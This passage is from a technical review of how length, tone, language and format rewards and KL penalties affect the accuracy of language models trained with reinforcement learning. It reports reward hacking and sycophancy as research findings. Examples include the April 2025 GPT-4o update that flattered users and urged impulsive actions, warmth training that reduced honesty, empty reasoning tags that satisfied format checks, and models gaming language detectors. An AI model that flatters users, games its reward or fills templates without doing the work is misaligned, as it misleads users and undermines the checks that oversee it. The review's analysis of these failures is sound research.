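| Short | 6 correct, 4 scattered | 1 correct, 4 with the same error, 5 scattered | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Medium | 9 correct, 1 different | 3 correct, 6 with the same error, 1 different | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Long | 6 correct, 4 scattered | 5 correct, 5 scattered | 55% | 100% | 45% |

"Scattered" answers are wrong and all different. The long policy is the only one whose most frequent answer to question B is correct, but its answers to both questions vary more than the medium policy's answers to question A. The medium policy is best for someone who reads one answer, while the long policy is best for someone who samples ten and takes the most common. Sampling more answers from the medium policy would not help with question B, because most of them give the same wrong result.

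Nohara and colleagues checked two other explanations for the peak. Policies with strong penalties still did worse when every run had the same computing time, which gave the short-answer runs more training steps. The decline at long lengths also remained when they doubled the limit on test answers from 32,000 tokens to 64,000. Most answers that overran the smaller limit also overran the larger one, so a tight limit was not the problem. Answers that never finish may still cause part of the decline, since they count as wrong and probably add to the scatter.

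Each penalty can change more about a policy than the length of its answers, so the results don't show that adding or removing tokens would by itself change accuracy. Answers can also get shorter for reasons unrelated to a penalty. In a preliminary run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, answers shortened and scores dropped when the researchers made 16 updates from each batch of sampled answers. With one update per batch, answers grew longer and scores stayed stable.

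### A penalty that came with higher accuracy

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, report a case in which a length penalty seems to have removed only waste. Their task, Flawed Fictions, asks whether a short story contains a plot hole. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, and also tested LiteReason, their own method, which replaces some of the written reasoning with vectors:

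| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 400 |
| Correctness only | 88.7% | 115 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 91.9% | 17 |
| LiteReason | 87.4% | 34 |
| LiteReason and length penalty | 93.5% | 6 |

Training on correctness alone, with no length penalty, accounted for most of the shortening, removing 71% of the tokens. The further gain in accuracy is small, because the three-point difference between the second and third rows amounts to two stories. The dataset has 414 stories and the test set about 62.

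The penalty was also mild. An answer that used the entire token allowance lost half a point, so a finished correct answer always outscored a wrong one. The penalty probably had a large effect on length because in most groups every answer became correct, and GRPO's normalisation amplifies even a small penalty in such groups.

A six-token response has room for little more than the yes or no, so the model must have learned to detect the plot holes without writing out any reasoning. It may have learned signs specific to this dataset, in which a program used language models to insert the plot holes into existing stories. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no training on the task, scored only 63%.

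Gurung and colleagues expect a length penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing, where the output is more than a yes or no. They didn't test this, but their second task gives some support. The model reads about 6,500 tokens of information about a novel and writes a plan for its next chapter. The reward is how much the plan helps another model predict the real chapter, minus half of how much it helps that model predict a random chapter from a different book.

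Training with this reward raised the score from 0.067 to 0.666 and shortened outputs only from 832 tokens to 721. LiteReason cut them to 193 tokens but scored only 0.478, losing almost a third of the gain. On Flawed Fictions, LiteReason lost only 4% of the gain with a similar reduction in length. Length isn't the only difference between the two methods, because a variant of LiteReason that still wrote 622 tokens also scored lower, at 0.560.

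### Shorter answers to open-ended requests

A correctness check separates good answers from bad ones by a whole point, but a graded quality score for an open-ended request may separate them by a few hundredths. A small length bonus can then reverse which answers training reinforces.

Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64. The average is 0.67, so the first two get positive advantages and the last two get negative ones. If the shortest answer, which is also the worst, gets a bonus of 0.05, its total becomes 0.69 and the average rises to 0.6825. The worst answer then has a positive advantage, and the second-best has a negative one although its score hasn't changed. If the scores had been 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same bonus would not have changed any signs.

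Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often GR³, a method that rescales an answer's quality score according to its length, reverses the sign of an advantage. Using stored answers and three sources of quality scores, they found that it reversed 11.7% of advantages. When they converted the same scores to 0 or 1, it reversed 0.3%.

Their own method, QGLAS, first computes advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage answer. The bonus is larger when the positive-advantage answers are close in quality. It can't change the sign of any advantage or reward a poor answer for being short.

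They trained two models on 13,000 prompts for instruction following, writing and decision support. They compared QGLAS with GR³ and with GRLC, an NVIDIA method that also adjusts rewards for length. The scores are averages over three benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
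| Quality and GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| Quality and GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| Quality and QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

All three methods cut length by about a third compared with quality-only training. GR³ and GRLC lost a quarter to a third of the quality improvement, while QGLAS kept nearly all of it. Since the outputs were about equally long, total length alone can't explain the loss under GR³ and GRLC.

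Sign reversals explain part of the lost improvement. When Weng and colleagues changed GR³ to set every advantage with a reversed sign to zero, Qwen3-4B kept 87% of the improvement instead of 75.5%, at almost the same length. A version of QGLAS that preserved the signs but used a bonus of fixed strength kept only 82%, so preserving the signs was not sufficient.

The averages do not show a decline in instruction following. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the instruction-following score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 under quality-only training, which has no length term. The results for that model come from one training run per method, while those for Qwen3-4B are averages of three.

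The experiment's larger limitation is that it doesn't measure answer depth directly. Its token counts include the model's private reasoning, so the visible answers may have shortened by much more or much less than a third. Its benchmarks score general quality or checkable instructions but don't count the necessary points or caveats that an answer leaves out. There is still little evidence on how training for brevity affects completeness.

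### Completeness and factual accuracy

Several experiments track completeness during training that does not reward brevity. They typically use a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. Many criteria are met when the answer mentions a particular point, so longer answers have more chances to satisfy them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to whether answers met the criteria that require something to be absent. Longer answers also contain more claims, each of which could be wrong. The paper reports these patterns as correlations, not as evidence that the rubric caused the growth.

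However, answers can become more complete without getting any longer. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) trains a model on medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark graded with rubrics. Answers reached the maximum length within 800 steps, but scores on the benchmark's hard questions kept rising. Completeness was among the qualities that improved most over the whole run.

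Reweighting the rubric criteria in a reward can shorten answers with no apparent loss of quality. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does this using a statistical method from educational testing. The resulting answers had a lower median length than those from plain GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Average rubric scores on two of the benchmarks were 0.1 to 0.7 points higher, so the shorter answers satisfied about as many criteria.

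*Health-SCORE* (2026) reports a larger reduction, from 683 tokens to 364, after training a health model with reusable rubrics. It warns that short answers can still result from shortcuts.

Rewards for factual accuracy can encourage brevity on their own. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, an answer with eight true claims out of ten scores 80%, while an answer with only two claims, both true, scores 100%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that many earlier attempts to train for such precision produced shorter and less detailed answers. A model trained this way may state fewer falsehoods but leave out most of what the reader needed.

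Rewarding coverage can make answers longer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for including facts from a checklist and penalises answers that exceed a length limit. Answers became longer and covered more facts, but the penalty stayed near zero because the model remained within the limit. A penalty that applies only above a limit limits padding without rewarding the model for leaving facts out.

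### Asking for brevity in the prompt

Prompting for short answers can show where they tend to fail, but not what a length reward would teach, because prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system that combines several language-model calls to answer medical questions, and groups 525 of its answers by length. Answers under 2,000 characters had an average rubric score of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000 and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The shortest answers left out required points, but they may also have been responses to different kinds of questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

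Counting omissions reliably is hard in any such test. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) shortens answers during generation, without training, and uses another language model to judge whether they are complete. The paper checks the judge with κ, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.97 for recognising answers that had been cut off, but only 0.26 for recognising missing content, which the judge reported too often. A training experiment that relied on such a judge could easily miscount the caveats a length penalty removed.

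Some benchmarks now deduct points for length, so their scores no longer measure completeness alone. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) puts the adjustment on HealthBench Hard at about 7.8 points per 1,000 characters. KMed-31B, a medical model whose training did not explicitly limit length, averages about 4,100 characters per answer and scores 25.3 after the adjustment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averages 1,700 characters and scores 41.2. The difference in length lowers KMed-31B's score by about 19 points relative to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so without the adjustment KMed-31B would be about three points ahead.

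## What rewards for tone and format do to accuracy

A program can count an answer's tokens exactly, but it has to estimate whether the answer is friendly or easy to read. Tone is how an answer treats the reader, for example warmly or agreeably. Presentation is how easy the text is to follow, which includes clear structure and keeping to one language. Machine-readable format is what software needs in order to find the parts of an answer, such as tags around the reasoning. Developers reward each of these differently, and each can affect accuracy in its own way:

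| Property | How developers compute the reward | How it could lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or agreeable tone | A judge model's score, or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Agreeing with a mistaken user scores higher than correcting them |
| Clear structure | A search for patterns such as numbered steps | A tidy wrong answer scores as well as an untidy correct one |
| One language | The share of words in the target language, or a language detector's yes or no | The model stops reasoning in the language it handles best |
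| Machine-readable format | A pattern match worth 1 or 0 | The model fills in the template without doing the work |

A pattern-matching clarity reward competed with accuracy in Lu and Jiang's MATH-500 runs. The evidence on rewards for tone, language and tags comes from other experiments, few of which test a correctness reward both with and without the added reward.

### Fine-tuning for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to sound warmer. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of user-donated chats. They prompted GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a caring, informal style without changing the facts, then trained the models on the rewritten answers for two passes.

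This study used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers without scoring what the model writes. The study can therefore show how training in a style affects accuracy, but not what happens when a reward for tone competes with a reward for correct answers.

Each model answered the same questions before and after training. Error rates rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories, 8.4 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 8.6 on MedQA (medical exam questions). The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average on any of the four tests.

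The researchers also added a sentence to some questions, such as a statement that the user felt sad or believed a particular wrong answer. The gap between warm and original models then changed as follows:

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

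These estimates come from different regressions, one of which gives 6.8 points for the first row. The warm models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often affirmed a user's belief whether or not it was true. But about two thirds of the 11-point gap was present when users stated no belief, so sycophancy can't fully explain it.

The warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point gap to 7.0. Scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, hardly changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only those two benchmarks would have missed most of the loss of accuracy.

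To check whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would do the same harm, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on cold versions of the answers that were direct, concise and neutral. The cold models' error rates were between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than the original models', and consistently lower than the warm models'.

GPT-4o made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones and keeping the information, according to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study. If GPT-4o had introduced factual errors while adding warmth, most would probably have survived in the cold answers too, so such errors are an unlikely cause of the loss of accuracy.

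The cold control has two weaknesses. GPT-4o's cold training used a lower learning rate than its warm training because the higher rate made cold training unstable. A concise style may also suit factual questions, which would make the cold models look better than models trained on ordinary answers. Comparing warm training with training on the unaltered conversations avoids the second problem.

### A control without a tone

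Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, using one version of the data with ChatGPT's original answers and another with warm rewrites. The table gives scores on the tests closest to those in the earlier study. MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

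| Model | Training answers | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 74% | 66% | 59% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 65% | 64% | 57% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm | 65% | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82% | 54% | 66% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 73% | 49% | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | Warm | 76% | 45% | 62% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | None | 73% | 49% | 68% | 68% |
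| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | Original | 70% | 35% | 58% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | Warm | 71% | 44% | 59% | 57% |

Across the three models, accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original answers, which served as the control, and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. The warm tone therefore added no loss on average. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between long chats and single factual questions, which makes the model forget some of what the tests require.

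A smaller loss remains on particular tests. Llama and Qwen3 scored four points lower on TriviaQA after warm training than after the control training, although the DeepSeek model scored nine points higher. The TriviaQA scoring required an exact match, so a correct answer in chattier wording could count as wrong.

This result doesn't overturn the earlier study, because the two experiments differ in several ways:

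- Shi and colleagues' models saw about five times as many conversations in training, counting repeats, and a small model may forget more under heavier training. The earlier study's cold training did little harm to three larger models, which is hard to explain if the conversations themselves cause the loss.
- TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice tests in the reply, while Ibrahim and colleagues collected free-text answers. Warmth may do more harm when the model has to compose an explanation.
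- The reply doesn't repeat the test in which users state a wrong belief about a factual question. Its own sycophancy test has almost no room for decline, since the untrained models resisted the user's view only 4 to 6% of the time.

Shi and colleagues' experiments with prompts also suggest that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. A prompt can't make a model forget anything, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Yet a warm system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message) lowered Llama's MedQA score from 55.0% to 42.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 75.6% to 73.2%. The same prompt raised Llama's GSM8K score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it organise its work.

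They then tried 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests, many from the tests' own training sets. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, called adaptive, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

With this data, warm training changed TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA scores by at most three points on any model. On MASK, however, honesty fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% for the DeepSeek model. The adaptive versions scored 42%, 51% and 62% respectively. Training for warmth in every reply therefore seems to reduce honesty even when it has little effect on factual recall. But MASK has only 125 questions, and this experiment had no version without a tone. The adaptive data also contained firm corrections of mistaken users, so it may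 have taught the models content as well as tone.

The two studies' results also differ for emotional users. Adding an emotional sentence to TriviaQA questions lowered the scores of the Llama and DeepSeek models without warmth training by four points each. It lowered the warm Llama's score by five points and the warm DeepSeek's by one. Warmth training didn't consistently make these models more sensitive to emotion.

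Warmth training may also make models less safe, and again the cause could be the warmth itself or the data. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful answers, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such change in their own test of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang instead train on warm, calming answers to disagreeable users, so that the model doesn't learn warmth only from friendly exchanges.

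### A reward for empathy

An experiment in an appendix to Shi and colleagues' paper is more relevant to the problem of competing rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer people who describe an emotional situation. The model first wrote a short analysis of the person's feelings and then a reply. A second language model gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for how well the analysis showed an understanding of the person, how well the reply expressed warmth, and how well it met the person's unspoken need.

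The empathy reward was the harmonic mean of these scores after rescaling, so a single low score reduced it sharply. For example, rescaled scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. A smaller term rewarded clear, objective and accurate replies, and each token beyond 768 incurred a penalty of 0.001.

After 500 steps, the model's empathy score on CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions, rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and MASK honesty from 26% to 20%. GSM8K stayed at 87%, while MedQA rose from 61% to 63% and a programming test from 45% to 49%.

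The declines amount to about 30 TriviaQA questions and eight MASK questions in a single run. For accuracy, the reward relied on the judge's impression, with no check against a reference. Every GRPO run used the empathy reward, so the experiment can't separate the empathy reward's effect from that of training on emotional conversations. It shows that a tone reward can coincide with lower factual recall when there is no correctness reward. A run with both rewards could test whether the correctness reward prevents the decline.

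### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a new reward interfering with an older one is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw on April 28. After the update, the model started to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

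Testing changes separately can miss such a problem. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one. Adding a signal that favours the flattering answer by 0.2 points leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.1, so the change seems safe. A second change with the same effect also seems safe when tested alone. With both in place, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training reinforces it even though the primary reward and its weight have not changed.

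However, only the user feedback is described as a reward signal. If memory and fresher data also encouraged flattery, they must have done so in some other way.

OpenAI did not publish:

- what the primary reward measured, or how much weight each reward had
- how training combined the rewards, and whether it normalised them
- results from a version trained without the feedback reward
- measurements of sycophancy or factual accuracy before and after the update

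The withdrawal is reasonable evidence that the update as a whole caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the feedback reward was the cause, because it reversed every change at once. OpenAI had internal data that outsiders lack, so its explanation deserves some weight, but the company called it an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". The episode is a plausible example of interference, but it lacks the comparison needed to confirm it.

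The account is more informative about why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process had no test for sycophancy. User approval couldn't serve as an independent check either, because the new reward already trained the model to win it.

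Unlike OpenAI's account, *DeepSeek-R1* plots the reward alongside a separate test of the main skill. During training with a learned helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek's researchers treat this as reward hacking.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

A response's language is easier to measure than its warmth. The researchers who trained DeepSeek-R1 rewarded it according to the share of its words that were in the target language. When they tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

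The loss of accuracy was larger in *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), which trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on grade-school mathematics problems in Ukrainian. Without a language reward, the model's reasoning switched almost entirely to English and accuracy rose sharply. With the reward, the reasoning stayed in Ukrainian but accuracy improved noticeably less. Restricting the sampling of unlikely words also prevented the switch, but lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points.

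A style reward can reduce accuracy even if it never makes a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and reasoning entirely in Ukrainian earns another. A correct answer in English then scores 1, the same as a wrong answer in Ukrainian. If the model solves 70% of problems in English and 50% in Ukrainian, its English attempts average 0.7 points and its Ukrainian ones 1.5, so training favors Ukrainian even though the model is less accurate in it.

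Training on this total favours Ukrainian however large the accuracy gap is, because the gap can't exceed one point. English would score higher on average here only if the language reward were worth less than 0.2. DeepSeek's loss may also have been small because a model that reasons about equally well in Chinese and English loses little by using only one of them.

The lower accuracy may be acceptable to a Ukrainian speaker who wants to follow the working, but someone who reads only the final number gets no benefit to make up for it.

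It is less clear whether mixing languages itself helps. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model, mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts on MATH-500 and 0.6% of its answers to English ones. Longer reasoning contained slightly more switching, which the paper interprets as a strategy for difficult problems. But the model often still failed when it switched entirely to another language after running into trouble, so switching may be more a sign of difficulty than a way to overcome it.

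*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that switching languages more often during reasoning had no significant effect on accuracy. This is compatible with the Ukrainian result, because a model can gain by moving to a language it handles better even if alternating between two languages brings no benefit. A language consistency reward would then be nearly harmless in a model's strongest language and more harmful in a weak one.

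How language consistency is measured matters too. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a method that uses a language detector to pass or fail each response as a whole and a judge model to score how well the reasoning aligns across languages. The trained model often wrote poor target-language reasoning mixed with many English and Chinese words. The paper attributes this to the model using its stronger languages to satisfy the judge and adding just enough of the target language to pass the detector.

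DeepSeek's word count would penalise each foreign word, so a response would need more than a few phrases in the right language to pass. But the count doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so a model could get full marks by filling its reasoning with repetitive sentences in the target language.

### Tags around empty reasoning

Format rewards are often the easiest to earn because a program checks only that certain markers are present and in the right order. They can raise measured accuracy, as when Lu and Jiang's model learned to put its answers in a box that the checker could read. But a model may supply the markers without the reasoning they are meant to contain.

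Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, saw this in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about videos of rooms. They asked it to write a description of the video inside reasoning tags and a short answer inside a second pair of tags. A response in the right format earned 1 point, and accuracy earned a separate reward. Some responses matched the required format but left the reasoning tags empty and gave only an answer.

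The researchers added a reward for length to discourage empty reasoning. Some responses then contained extra pairs of reasoning and answer tags, which made them longer without adding any reasoning. Together, the two rewards didn't measure whether the model had analyzed the video carefully.

The format reward rose to its maximum early in training, while the accuracy reward increased slowly. That pattern alone doesn't show interference, because the format reward no longer affects GRPO's advantages once every answer satisfies the format. Liao and colleagues don't report how common the empty responses were or whether they were less accurate.

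They did compare three ways of training the model. These are scores on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial questions about videos, with two of its eight categories shown separately:

| Training | Average | Counting objects | Relative direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 21.4 | 27.7 |
| Tagged reasoning | 29.6 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Tagged observation | 31.2 | 34.6 | 41.8 |
| Short answer, no tags or format reward | 35.4 | 53.6 | 30.9 |

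The model without tags had the best average because it was much better at counting objects and estimating object and room sizes. The models with tags were better at judging direction, so written reasoning seems to have helped with some questions.

These differences can't be attributed to the format reward, because the prompts changed along with it. Asking this model to reason lowered its average score before any training. If reasoning hurts the model on most questions, its answers may have been more accurate when it left the tags empty, and a reward that forced it to fill them could have made its answers worse. Training with the tagged prompt but no format reward would show how much of the gap comes from the reward.

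## How a strong KL penalty limits learning and exploration

If the reference policy rarely solves a question, a policy that reliably solves it must be very different, and the KL penalty can then be larger than the reward for a correct answer. The penalty therefore limits learning most on the questions where the reference policy is weakest.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training maximises

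J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Since the divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, both terms fit under one average:

J(π) = −β · E_π[ ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

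The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best possible policy.

This formula has the same form as the idealised training step behind the covariance law, with 1/β in place of η. Repeated training steps multiply their factors together, but exp(r/β) is applied only once, to a fixed reference policy. Answers with equal rewards keep the same proportions to one another as in the reference policy.

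Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The best policy then has the reference policy's odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), multiplied by exp(1/β). This table gives the resulting success rates:

| Reference policy's success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
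| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

The third row shows how sharply the limit depends on β. If the reference policy is right 0.1% of the time, a policy that is always right has a divergence from it of at least ln(1000), or about 6.9. At β = 0.5, the penalty for that shift is about 3.5 points of reward for a gain of one, so the best policy hardly moves. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.69, and the best policy makes nearly the whole shift. Its success rate passes 50% when β falls to about 0.145.

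A developer who tunes β on questions that the model already gets right half the time would see almost no difference between 0.1 and 0.2. On the questions in the third row, the same choice changes the highest achievable success rate by more than 80 percentage points.

### Why published coefficients are on different scales

The table applies when the reward gap between correct and wrong answers is 1 and the penalty is on the divergence of whole answers. Training recipes often differ in one or both, so readers can't simply look up a published β in the table.

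Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, the gap is 2, and β = 0.4 has the same effect as β = 0.2 in the table.

GRPO changes the gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers during training, because it divides the reward, but not the KL penalty, by the group's standard deviation. With very large groups, training settles where the log-odds of a correct answer have risen by 1/(β · √(p(1 − p))) instead of 1/β, where p is the success rate at that point. If the reference policy gets a question right 0.1% of the time and β = 0.5, the success rate settles at about 17% instead of 0.7%.

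Many implementations also average the divergence over an answer's tokens. Suppose a 500-token answer has a total divergence of 5, or 0.01 per token. With β = 0.04, a penalty on the total subtracts 0.2 from the score, and a penalty on the average subtracts 0.0004. For this answer, a coefficient of 0.04 on the average has the same effect as 0.00008 on the total. This conversion doesn't hold for GRPO, because its formula, as given in *DAPO*, also averages the reward's part of the update over the tokens, so much of the factor of 500 cancels.

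Some training recipes follow the derivation more closely. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply the penalty at every token and sum it over the answer. They set β to 0.05 for written mathematical reasoning, 0.01 for problems solved by writing programs, and 0.3 for logic puzzles, reading comprehension and similar tasks. Under the formula, a model trained with β = 0.3 can reach a 97% success rate on a question that the reference policy gets right half the time, but only 2.7% on one that it gets right 0.1% of the time.

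### How the estimator changes the penalty

Training software can't add up the divergence over every possible answer, so it estimates the divergence from the answers it samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. For each sampled token, let ρ be the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. The estimators are

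K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

Both have the right average, because ρ averages 1 over the policy's own samples. K3 tends to vary less from sample to sample.

The software can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Changing the model's parameters changes both the estimate for a given answer and the chance of sampling that answer, and the true gradient of the divergence includes both effects. Adding the estimate to the loss captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the second.

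For K1, the first part averages zero. Subtracting K1 from the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, and adding it to the loss gives no penalty at all, only noise. For K3, both parts matter, so either placement alone gives a different gradient from the intended one:

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
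| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Close to that of the reversed divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π) | Stable |

GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss. The reversed divergence is large when the policy abandons answers that the reference policy often gives, but it hardly penalises the policy for adopting answers that the reference policy rarely gives. This changes the limit on learning. Take an answer that is one token long, which the reference policy gets right 0.1% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1 and no normalisation. With K3 in the loss, the success rate p settles where p(1 − p) = β(p − 0.001):

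| β | K1 in the reward | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 95% |

At β = 0.5, K3 in the loss limits the probability of the rare correct answer far less. At β = 0.05 it limits that probability more, because it keeps some probability on the wrong answers that the reference policy preferred.

A similar example suggests why K3 does so much damage when it is included in the reward. Suppose the policy gives an answer 4% of the time and the reference policy gives it 99.9% of the time. K1 is −3.2, so subtracting it raises the reward for that answer and moves the policy back towards the reference. K3 is +20.8, so subtracting it lowers the reward, which makes the answer even less likely and moves the policy further away. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the estimator's high bias and variance, and this reversed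 incentive is one effect of the bias.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β from 0.05 to 1. Accuracy was higher at lower β in both stable configurations. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss. For Qwen, the relative gains were 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on three college science tests. For Llama, they were 16% and 4%.

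Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients produce better models. That may be right, but some of K1's lead could come from a weaker penalty, because the same β doesn't restrict the policy equally in both configurations. In the one-token example, β = 0.05 limits the success rate to 95% with K3 in the loss but has almost no effect with K1 in the reward. Comparing the configurations at equal measured divergence would help separate the two explanations.

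They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs. With β fixed at 0.1, every configuration did worse than training without a penalty.

### Correct answers that training never samples

Lowering β raises the success rate of the best policy, but training can still fail to find that policy because some correct answers may never appear among the samples.

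At the first step, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero, and β does not affect which answers the model gives. If the model gives a solution 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 answers is unlikely to contain it, whatever the value of β.

The problem is much worse when the model is right once in a million attempts. With β = 0.05, the best policy would answer such a question correctly 99.8% of the time. But even 1,000 groups of 16 answers have only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, with or without the penalty.

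The penalty does affect exploration later in training. Learning from other questions may make a rare solution more common, but a strong penalty limits that increase. If the penalty holds the success rate at 0.7%, about 11% of groups of 16 sampled answers contain a correct one, compared with about 89% if the rate rises to 13%. A weaker penalty can therefore help the model sample a good solution more often once training has started to favour it, but it can't produce a solution that the model never samples.

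Xi and colleagues address this problem by changing where the model starts. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If it starts with the first nine steps of a correct solution, it finishes correctly half the time and has successes to learn from. Training can then include earlier and earlier starting points until the model solves the problem from the beginning.

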